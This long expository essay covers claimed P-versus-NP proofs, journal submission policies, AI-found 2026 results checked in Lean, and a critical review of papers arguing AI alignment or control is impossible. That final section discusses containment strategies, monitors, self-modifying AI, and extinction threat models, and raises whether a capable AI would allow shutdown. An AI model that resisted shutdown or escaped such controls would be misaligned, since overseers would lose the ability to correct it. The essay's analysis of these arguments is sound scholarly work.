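Gerhard Woeginger's *The P-versus-NP page* lists papers that claim to settle whether P equals NP. It listed 116 attempts when he stopped updating it in September 2016, according to Wikipedia's *Gerhard J. Woeginger*. Of the first 38 entries, 17 conclude that P equals NP and 17 that it does not, so at least 17 are wrong. One, from 2003, looks like a joke. It argues that P does not equal NP because, if it did, competent computer scientists could quickly have found a proof. Several papers on the list had passed peer review.

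Woeginger notes that experts have checked and accepted only one paper on the list, and it does not settle the question. In 1986 and 1987 Ted Swart, of the University of Guelph, claimed to have expressed an NP-complete problem about routes through a network as a linear program of polynomial size. A linear program is the problem of finding the best values of some quantities subject to linear inequalities. Algorithms can solve it in polynomial time, so Swart's claim would have meant that P equals NP. In 1988 Mihalis Yannakakis proved that any symmetric linear program of Swart's kind for the travelling salesman problem must be exponentially large. This refuted Swart's papers and ruled out any revision that kept the same approach.

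*Has anything interesting ever come out of a claimed proof that P=NP* (2015) discusses that question on Computational Complexity, the blog of complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Swart's papers are arguably an example, although the interesting result was Yannakakis's. A 2012 theorem removed the symmetry condition from that result. In 2016, an academic publisher still brought out a book that presented hard problems as polynomial-size linear programs.

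Journals have mostly responded by limiting how often an author may submit claimed proofs. Allender (2025), in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*, recalls editing a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and often reviewing such papers himself because referees were hard to find. Three ACM journals now allow an author one submission on P versus NP or related questions in any 24 months, including resubmissions, unless the editor invites another. Theory of Computing's *P/NP policy* explains that such rules exist because authors send in small corrections of the errors referees found, which leaves the referees to do the debugging. The journal says it still welcomes papers on the subject.

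These rules resemble what Bailly recommended in Paris, since every author gets a first reading but cannot keep asking for reconsideration. They are better suited to an open question than the Academy's ban was, because one of these papers could be right.

Mathematical Sciences Publishers' *About submissions dealing with important open problems* is stricter, requiring anyone who submits a proof of a famous conjecture, or a new proof of Fermat's last theorem, to enclose a signed letter from a mathematician at a research university certifying that the paper is correct. The rule moves the first reading from the publisher to the author's acquaintances, so it is hardest on authors who know no such mathematician. These letters can also be wrong, since one of Dudley's angle trisectors had one.

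### Quick tests

Most specialists do not volunteer to find the mistakes in claimed proofs. Computational Complexity (2009) says that debunking them is not worth most experts' time, and that anyone who has argued with a few of their authors will agree. The same post suggests asking, as a quick test, how the author gets around the known barriers. These are theorems showing that certain broad styles of argument cannot prove P ≠ NP, in some cases assuming that secure cryptography exists.

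In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, tells readers to ignore the author's credentials, because judging by them has led to catastrophic mistakes in the history of mathematics. He recommends asking instead why the argument does not also apply to 2-SAT, in which each clause has only two variables.

In 2-SAT, a clause "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true. An algorithm can follow chains of these implications, and the formula has no solution only if the chains lead from some variable being true to it being false, and back again. This takes polynomial time, even though n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments. A proof that 3-SAT is hard because there are so many assignments to try would also prove that 2-SAT is hard, which is false. Aaronson is fairly sure that every attempt he has seen fails a test of this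 kind.

In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a paper that a similar check would have stopped. One of its authors was a deputy editor-in-chief. The paper's main theorem was that any algorithm must take essentially dⁿ steps to solve problems in which each of n variables takes one of d values, subject to constraints. The theorem explicitly covered constraints on only two variables at a time, but Ryan Williams had published an algorithm for that case more than twenty years earlier that takes about d^(0.8n) steps.

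Allender and Williams asked the journal to retract the paper. The editor-in-chief declined because he had found no evidence of misconduct, but a theorem that contradicts a known algorithm is wrong even if the authors and editors acted honestly. The journal agreed to print a reply. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) objects that the proof makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

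In the comments on Allender's blog post, a defender of the paper said that suggesting other algorithms might exist was like saying there could be aliens. Allender replied with an example from linear programming. In the 1970s, nearly everyone solved these problems with versions of one method, all of them slow in the worst case, and someone might have argued that no polynomial-time method was possible. Then Leonid Khachiyan found one that worked quite differently. Little more than a year after this exchange, 3-SAT itself turned out to have an unexpected algorithm.

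### Limits that were only assumed

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, better algorithms for 3-SAT could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems that its compiler last checked on 10 August 2026, gives the best algorithm's running time as about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n). Decades of work had brought the exponent down from n to 0.386n.

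Eleven weeks later the hypothesis was refuted. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output with no human input. The paper's references include three works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system with no obvious connection to satisfiability. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result.

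Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (*Computational Complexity*, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length. It therefore also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as clauses get longer. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. A month after the first announcements, Cook described an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study its refutation with Williams.

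One of the many results that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns finding k points that are all linked to one another in a network of n points. Trying every group of k takes about nᵏ steps, and researchers had proved that this is essentially the best possible if the hypothesis is true. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer implies anything about the problem because the hypothesis is false. As Fortnow points out, the conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

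The refutation also doesn't give faster algorithms for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. If a travelling salesman problem with n cities becomes a formula with n² variables, the new algorithm's exponent is n² multiplied by a factor that shrinks extremely slowly. That is far larger than the exponent n of existing methods, which take 2ⁿ steps. A subexponential algorithm for everything in NP would require solving 3-SAT with an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of variables.

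Two assumptions about problems that can be solved faster had been disproved earlier the same month. Both were that no algorithm could lower the exponent in the standard method's running time by any fixed amount. The first concerned 3SUM, the task of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. The standard method sorts the list and then, for each number, starts with the smallest and largest of the others. If the three add up to too little, it replaces the smaller of these two with the next number up, and if they add up to too much, it replaces the larger with the next one down. Each of the n numbers needs at most about n of these moves, so the total is about n². The second concerned the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points. For each point in turn, the standard method checks whether going through that point shortens the best route so far between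 each pair, which takes about n³ steps.

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 by simplifying and strengthening a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. Even ignoring constant factors, a list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 halved the running time. But the hypotheses had ruled out any fixed reduction in the exponent, so even these tiny reductions show that the hypotheses are false. About 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, so they now have faster algorithms too.

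Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes Gasarch wrote two years earlier about why people believed these hypotheses. For 3SUM, he could offer only that many people had tried and failed to beat n², and that he shared the common opinion. He had a better reason to believe P ≠ NP, since a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. He wished 3SUM had a theorem like that but doubted anyone would find one.

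Multiplication was a similar case. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps, and in 2019 two mathematicians found a method that reached this bound. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that beats it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives its running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For this to be half of n log n, log n itself would have to be a number with trillions of digits.

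All these limits rested mainly on a record of failure, but the people who had failed were capable and knew the field, so it was reasonable to use the limits as working assumptions. Computer scientists also stated them openly as conditions in each theorem, which von Neumann had not done with the assumptions in his proof. When the conditions turned out to be false, anyone could see which results had lost their support.

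### Limits with a proof

Other assumed limits became theorems that autumn, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns long lists of equations of the form x − y = c, in clock arithmetic with k hours, so the value of one variable in an equation fixes the other. If all the equations can hold together, a solution is easy to find by guessing one value and following the consequences. But Khot conjectured that, for a large enough k, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even to distinguish a list in which 99 per cent of the equations can hold together from one in which at most 1 per cent can.

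The proof, which OpenAI released in October, implies that many standard methods of approximation are the best possible. For example, suppose we want to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and guaranteeing any higher percentage has now been proved NP-hard. A fast method with a higher guarantee has not been proved impossible, but it would make P equal to NP, so the limit still depends on the unproved assumption that they differ. Before the proof, it also depended on the Unique Games Conjecture.

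The proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, does not depend on any hypothesis. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the determinant subtracts half the products and the permanent adds them all. The minus signs make it possible to calculate the determinant of an n by n table in about n³ steps. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be calculated with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

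Anthropic and OpenAI both proved this on 23 November 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)). Ignoring a constant in the exponent, this is n raised to the power of the cube root of log n. That power eventually exceeds any fixed number, so no polynomial is enough. It grows very slowly, though, and is only about 2.4 for a table with a million rows. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, and nobody knows where the true minimum lies between the two.

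No new algorithm can overturn this theorem, because it covers every possible sequence of additions and multiplications. But the proof excludes number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, because adding and subtracting are the same in those systems and the permanent equals the determinant. The proof also applies only to exact values. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda had already published a polynomial-time method in 2004 that approximates the permanent of any table without negative entries.

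P versus NP remains open. Aaronson writes that his confidence that P ≠ NP dropped from 97 to 95 per cent when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96 per cent after the VP ≠ VNP result. The first change was small because P ≠ NP is a much weaker claim than the hypothesis. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is still very far from polynomial.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually by a computer. In 1998 he announced a proof that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack fruit. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not check everything. This gave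 Hales a reason to want a formal proof, and he and his colleagues finished one in 2014.

Lean is the program that checked the 2026 proofs. As with the seL4 proof, readers have to trust the checker and understand the statement. Lean's developers reported a fault in it in 2026, but the larger risk is that the formal statement does not mean what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's last theorem stated for all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement because a statement only has to make sense.

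Nobody could prove that version, so its author would soon notice the mistake. An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally adds a condition that no numbers can meet, the theorem becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it that doesn't establish anything about Fermat's equation.

Even reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, which carries a million-dollar prize, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines matter to the statement. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of those lines.

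The formal statement may also be a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena reports that 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these the code did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. But by November OpenAI's authors had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

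### Machine checking as a test for submissions

Machine checking removes much of the work that led institutions to refuse papers. For a famous problem, a journal can write the formal statement, have experts check it once, and then test every submission against it. Google DeepMind already maintains a public collection of formally stated conjectures. An author could use Lean to find gaps in a proof, as often as necessary, before any referee saw the paper. The ACM's 24-month limit would have little purpose for papers that pass such a test, and the Paris Academy's commissioners could have used one to check Ancelot's ten memoirs.

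Machine checking can still take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Authors also have to put their proofs into Lean, or get an AI model to do it. A journal that accepted only proofs in Lean would turn away correct proofs by people who could not do this, so there is good reason to offer machine checking as an extra route and keep ordinary refereeing.

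Lean also does not explain a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. She also complained that it cited earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not stand in the way. The 2009 blog post had recommended looking for that discussion as a quick test. When a formal proof is available, readers no longer need the discussion to decide whether to reject the argument, but it can still help them understand it.

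Hexagon, the repository that carries Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because language models had made them so easy to produce.

### The Clay Institute's two-year wait

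The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including P versus NP, and it does not read submissions. Its terms, which date from 2018 and appear in *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), resemble Wolfskehl's. A solution must normally appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, survive at least two years of examination, and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Only then will the institute consider appointing a committee to study it. The institute does not have to explain its decision to anyone. It argues that it does not need to search for solutions because a plausible one would be "effectively unmissable".

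That is probably true of work by established mathematicians, but less so of work by an unknown author whose paper no referee will read. Under its rules, the institute may relax its conditions on publication if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.

In 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute had to apply these rules to proofs that a computer had already checked. When OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as deliberately unhurried. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*,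 says the formal proof is 17.4 million lines long.

Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, acknowledges that the rules were written when formal verification was far less developed. The institute says it is keeping them because they concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. The 2018 rules require acceptance but do not mention understanding. They also refer to awarding the prize to one person or several solvers, and do not cover a proof that a model found.

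The wait used to give mathematicians time to find errors, but Lean now does most of that checking. It is still reasonable to wait for people to understand the proof before awarding a prize meant to reward a contribution to mathematics, and waiting delays only the money. Number theorists have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can remove that assumption now.

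## Arguments that AI alignment or control is impossible

Most arguments that nobody can align or control advanced AI start from proven theorems. No new algorithm will overturn Turing's halting theorem, for example, because it has a proof, unlike the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The step from such theorems to real AI systems is doubtful, and some of the arguments have steps that no theorem covers.

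### Deciding whether a program will harm people

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the halting theorem and follows Rice's proof, with harm as the property. Suppose a program called Harm could tell whether running any program on any input would harm people. It could then be given a program that runs another program, T, on an input I in isolation and then does something harmful. This combined program harms people exactly when T stops, so Harm would reveal whether T stops, which no program can do for every T and I.

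To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that takes in the state of the world, acts on the world, and can simulate any other program. Such a machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether running it will harm people.
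2. A superintelligent machine can run any program on any input.
3. To contain the machine, a control strategy must block everything harmful and allow everything else.
4. The strategy would therefore have to determine, for every program and input, whether running it will harm people.
5. So no control strategy can contain a superintelligent machine.

The first premise is a theorem. The second is true by definition, but the definition does not involve intelligence. A laptop with enough memory can also simulate any program, so if someone connected one to dangerous equipment, the same argument would prove that nobody can contain a laptop. But people contain laptops by choosing which programs to run on them. Aaronson's advice to check whether a claimed proof that P ≠ NP would also prove something false applies here too.

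*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes a similar objection. It points out that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but that people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. Engineers could likewise design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

The third premise sets a very high standard, because a strategy fails if it ever blocks a harmless program. A cautious strategy could block every program it cannot prove safe. It would never let a harmful program through, and its only fault would be blocking some harmless ones. One of these might be the program built from T and I, which nobody would need to run.

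Another strategy is to watch a program while it runs and stop it when it starts to do harm. The theorem is about prediction, so it does not rule this out. Real harm is seldom easy to recognise, though, and a monitor might detect it too late.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered limiting AI to programs that people can verify, but rejected the idea. They argued that verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose language and take in the state of the world. But the verified kernel seL4 is written in C, a general-purpose language. Their point about the state of the world is stronger, because the seL4 team could write down what a kernel should do, but nobody has a formal definition of harm to people. The lack of such a definition is a serious problem, but it is unrelated to the halting theorem.

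Alfonseca and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle in the abstract of their first version. In the abstract of the published 2021 paper, they narrowed the claim to "total containment". They added in the paper that approximate methods would leave, at best, "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which could be an acceptable risk. But IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the researchers had shown it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI.

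### Machines built to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but argue that designers can avoid it. They assume that a judge already exists, a program that examines an AI's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. No program can tell, for every AI, whether that AI will always satisfy the judge. But designers can begin with components that provably have the right property, rather than with an arbitrary AI, and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

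Melo and colleagues particularly want systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network always stops, because it turns an input into an output with a fixed number of operations. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so in principle somebody could try them all and show each output to the judge. This is hopeless for all but tiny inputs, because even 34 characters of text take up 272 bits, which allows more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

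An easier design has the judge check each of the network's outputs before it is released. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless standard answer instead. This means nobody has to verify the network itself, and the only requirement is that the network and the judge both finish running.

This guarantee can fail for AI agents, which work in a loop and use the result of one step to choose the next. The loop may never end, and the judge has approved only single steps. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving it a goal that includes a growing penalty for time:

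U = R − C(t)

Here R is the reward for the state the agent has reached, and C(t) is a penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter guarantees that the agent stops, but the penalty works only if the agent pursues U. Melo and colleagues set out to determine whether an AI actually pursues the goal its designers gave it.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. The judge is still the hardest part, because whether computer code or laboratory instructions do harm depends on what people later do with them, and many acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable result. But Melo and colleagues show that one system can have a proven guarantee, relative to a given judge, even though no procedure can check every system.

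### AI that rewrites itself

An AI that changes its own code may lose whatever guarantee it started with. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises this objection to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. (AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) A guarantee for a self-modifying AI would have to cover every system it might become. Gumbau Mezquita relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. The complete run of a program that stops is a finite structure, so one could use such a list to identify the programs that never stop.

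Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem rules out only an algorithm that works in every case. A chess program could keep rewriting its method of choosing moves forever and still never make an illegal move, as long as it had a time limit and a fixed final routine that replaced any illegal move with a legal one.

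The same idea works for other properties that people can define formally. A checker that the AI cannot alter could require proof that a new version's actions are safe before letting it run. Every version that ran would then be safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, because the AI has to pass up changes it cannot prove safe. This definition of "general" requires that an AI be free to rewrite itself in any way, and it is doubtful that an AI needs this freedom to be extremely capable.

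Gumbau Mezquita also argues that people cannot solve the problem by having a second AI supervise the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself have to be a general AI and so would need its own supervisor. The proof checker Lean is a counterexample wherever an AI can supply a formal proof, since Lean is far simpler than the AI models whose proofs it checks. An endless chain of supervisors is a more serious worry for goals that nobody knows how to state formally.

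One part of the paper depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ PSPACE. Gumbau Mezquita describes checking a single finite system as intractable in the worst case because the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If P equals PSPACE, a fast method could still exist. The assumption is weaker than P ≠ NP, and no algorithm known in 2026 undermines it.

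Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, go further and conclude that misalignment is inevitable. In their main text they argue that nobody can fully predict or control how sufficiently powerful AI will behave. But a system can be unpredictable in this sense and still behave well, just as many programs stop even though no algorithm can determine which ones do. Their experiments cannot support the mathematical claim, because they measured how far language models' opinions varied and shifted as the models debated ten ethical topics.

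### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot have both full control of an advanced AI and full safety. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes a workout would be beneficial.

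His argument can be put like this:

1. Explicit control is impossible, because no AI can obey the order "Disobey!"
2. Under delegated control, the AI makes the decisions, so people are not in control.
3. Implicit and aligned control are compromises that give up some control for some safety.
4. So no kind of control provides both complete control and complete safety.
5. When the survival of humanity is at stake, partial safety is not enough.
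6. So the control problem has no solution.

The first premise is a version of the liar paradox. An AI that obeys the order "Disobey!" has disobeyed, and one that disobeys it has obeyed. But no soldier or employee can obey that order either, so the paradox is not specific to AI. It also has little to do with control as Yampolskiy defines it in *Impossibility Results in AI*, his survey with Mario Brcic. There, one system controls a second if the first can influence the second to bring about the states the first wants, and "Disobey!" does not describe any state of the world. The car that stops on the highway is a much better objection to explicit control.

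On delegated control, Yampolskiy's main target is a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy reasonably objects that these improved people would not be us, and we might reject what they wanted. He also claims, mistakenly, that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours because otherwise it would not be very useful. A doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still be useful by knowing more medicine.

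The third premise holds only if control means literal obedience. A passenger who says "stop the car" normally wants to stop without being hit by a truck, so a car that pulls over first does what the passenger wants. People can also keep direct control of a few decisions, such as when to switch a system off, and delegate others. Whether a very capable AI would let itself be switched off is an important question that this argument does not resolve.

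Yampolskiy does not apply the fifth premise consistently. He writes that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety", but later accepts that a compromise between capability and control could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". If a limited risk can be acceptable, the conclusion does not follow.

He also cites evidence from other fields, arguing that a solution to the control problem would contradict several established impossibility theorems. That holds only if controlling AI requires exactly the goals those theorems exclude. For example, databases reach agreement on transactions every day without contradicting the theorem of Fischer and colleagues, because their designers changed a premise or accepted a weaker guarantee.

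Yampolskiy's survey with Brcic is more careful. It sorts impossibility theorems into five groups, by whether they depend on deduction, on cases that nobody can tell apart, on the limits of learning from examples, on trade-offs between goals, or on how much computation a problem requires. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems were too specific or had hidden assumptions that limited their use. They concluded that the deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, a much weaker claim than saying that control is impossible.

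One of the results Yampolskiy quotes, from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, is that a regulator responding only to errors can never be perfect, because if it kept the error at exactly zero it would have nothing to respond to. This imperfection can matter very little. A thermostat, for example, has to let a room cool slightly before it turns on the heating, but it still keeps the room comfortable.

### Ellen and Landry on the control loop

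Remmelt Ellen, who draws on the work of Forrest Landry, argues that even adequate control is out of reach. Ellen's post *The Control Problem* concerns a particular kind of AI: learning machinery that no longer needs people to operate it, maintain it or make its parts. To keep such machinery safe, its control system would have to detect what is happening around it, model its surroundings, simulate the effects of its actions, compare those effects with what people need, and correct them. It would then have to start again. The argument has five steps:

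1. Machinery of this kind can keep its effects within safe limits only by running this loop.
2. Every stage has limits. Sensors miss things, models leave things out, small disturbances grow unpredictably, and corrections come late.
3. The gaps at each stage combine, and errors build up over time.
4. Some of the uncontrolled effects could make the world unliveable for people.
5. So nobody can guarantee that the long-term risk of human extinction stays below an acceptable level.

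The first two steps are plausible. Made-up figures can illustrate the third. If each of the five stages handles 99 per cent of effects, and the gaps are unrelated, the whole loop handles about 95 per cent.

But a control system does not have to handle every effect. A thermostat can keep a room's temperature steady, even though nobody can predict how the air will move, because it measures the temperature and reacts. A second pass through the loop can also catch errors the first missed, unless the system cannot detect them at all. Ellen accepts that no control is complete and that the question is whether possible control exceeds necessary control. The post lists many limits on possible control but does not estimate how much is necessary, so the fifth step does not yet follow.

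Ellen could fairly reply that a thermostat works because somebody already knew that temperature mattered. Nobody has a complete list of the many conditions people depend on. Manufacturers sold CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, for more than forty years before chemists realised in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, so people did correct the mistake, but they had decades to do it. Self-maintaining machinery that expanded quickly might not leave that much time. How quickly it would expand is an empirical question that can't be answered from general limits on sensors and models.

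### Substrate-needs convergence

Ellen's second argument has a stronger conclusion, that machinery of this kind would eventually kill everyone. Many writers on AI risk expect AI systems to seek resources because resources help with almost any goal. Ellen instead describes a form of natural selection that would operate whatever the AI's goals were. He calls it substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material the machinery is made of.

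1. Parts wear out, so self-sufficient machinery must keep making new ones.
2. Parts and code vary, and the variants whose effects help to produce more of the same kind become more common.
3. The machinery as a whole therefore tends to change its surroundings in ways that favour its own production.
4. The conditions that favour it are mostly different from those that people need.
5. The control loop cannot prevent these changes.
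6. So the machinery eventually makes the world lethal to people.

One objection is that selection needs variation, and engineers can make accidental variation extremely rare. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a piece of code and uses whatever the majority contain at each point. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, two copies will be wrong there only about three times in a trillion. A factory that checks every part against a fixed plan would leave very little variation for selection to act on.

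The best answer is that Ellen's machinery learns, so it also changes its plans on purpose. Comparing copies can show that a part matches its plan, but not that the plan is safe for people. This answer is good, but it makes the argument depend on how the AI chooses its new plans. An aligned AI would try to reject dangerous plans, so the conclusion needs the fifth premise. That premise comes from the first argument and has the same gap.

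It is also unclear whether the machinery would need conditions that are lethal to people. Ellen's example is chip production, which involves temperatures above 1,400 °C, but factories already produce such temperatures inside furnaces while people work nearby. Ellen replies that temperature is a misleading example because it is easy to measure and control locally, unlike innumerable other conditions the machinery would need. The post does not show that these conditions would have to be met across the whole planet. According to the post, hardware also tolerates a much wider range of conditions than human bodies do. Machinery that runs well at room temperature has no need to change it, though it would also have less reason to stop the temperature from changing.

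Ellen claims that the probability of extinction converges on certainty and that any other trend is strictly impossible. Any fixed yearly risk, including that of asteroid impacts, has this property. With a risk of one in a thousand each year, the chance of survival falls to half after 693 years. With one in a million, it takes about 693,000 years. If the risk starts at one in a thousand and halves every year, however, the total never exceeds one in 500. Ellen's claim therefore needs a proof that the yearly risk cannot fall in this way.

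Ellen states that the post leaves out the formal reasoning, so it is an outline rather than a theorem. The argument still deserves attention because, if its premises are true, it rules out reducing the risk to an acceptable level as well as eliminating it. It applies only to machinery that can do without people, so an AI that depends on human workers for its chips and electricity falls outside Ellen's definition.

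### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give a complete proof, with explicit definitions, that no AI can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. An AI is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if a group of people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

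The simplest version of the proof, for an AI that always gives some response, uses a program G that asks the AI whether G stops. G runs forever if the AI answers yes and stops if it gives any other response. An accurate AI cannot answer yes, because G would then run forever, so it must give some other response, and G stops. Anyone who trusts the AI to be accurate can therefore conclude that G stops, but the AI can never correctly say so.

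Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result in several ways. One version replaces stopping with entering a "harmful" state. Another concerns an AI that gives probabilities and may be wrong by up to 0.25. Even then, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the AI always answers "don't know" about it.

A third version sets a time limit of T steps, where T can be any number. The program stops at once if the AI answers that the program will not stop within T steps, and otherwise runs forever. People who trust the AI can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop within the limit, but the AI needs almost T steps before it can safely give that answer. The result therefore does not depend on computers having unlimited memory or time. None of these arguments uses a hardness assumption, so the refutations of 2026 do not affect them.

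The most important modelling premise is the definition of human-level reasoning, which people do not satisfy either. If Ann never says anything false, and somebody builds a lamp that lights at noon unless she has said that it will, then she cannot say that it will light. She stays silent and the lamp lights, as anyone who trusts her could have predicted. By the same standard, Ann does not have human-level reasoning, although nothing is wrong with her reasoning. She cannot give the correct prediction because the lamp depends on what she says. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than AI in general, and they acknowledge that an AI limited in this way could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

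The first version of the paper used "safe" for an accurate system and "AGI" for one with human-level reasoning. The new terms are better, because readers could easily have taken the old ones to mean that a capable AI must be dangerous. The theorem about harmful programs assumes that the AI checking them never enters a harmful state. An AI that was harmless, never wrong, and said "don't know" only about programs designed to trap it would be a great success for alignment.

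### The cost of agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a communication problem. N agents, including people and AI systems, must agree on M objectives to within a margin ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that once M or N is large enough, the agents must exchange a substantial amount of information, however rational they are and however much computing power they have. Because this is a limit on information, it does not depend on any assumption about which problems are computationally hard.

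Computing power does not help. For example, telling someone a number between 0 and 1 to within about a thousandth takes ten bits, however fast their computer is. Telling them 1,000 unrelated numbers of this kind takes about 10,000 bits.

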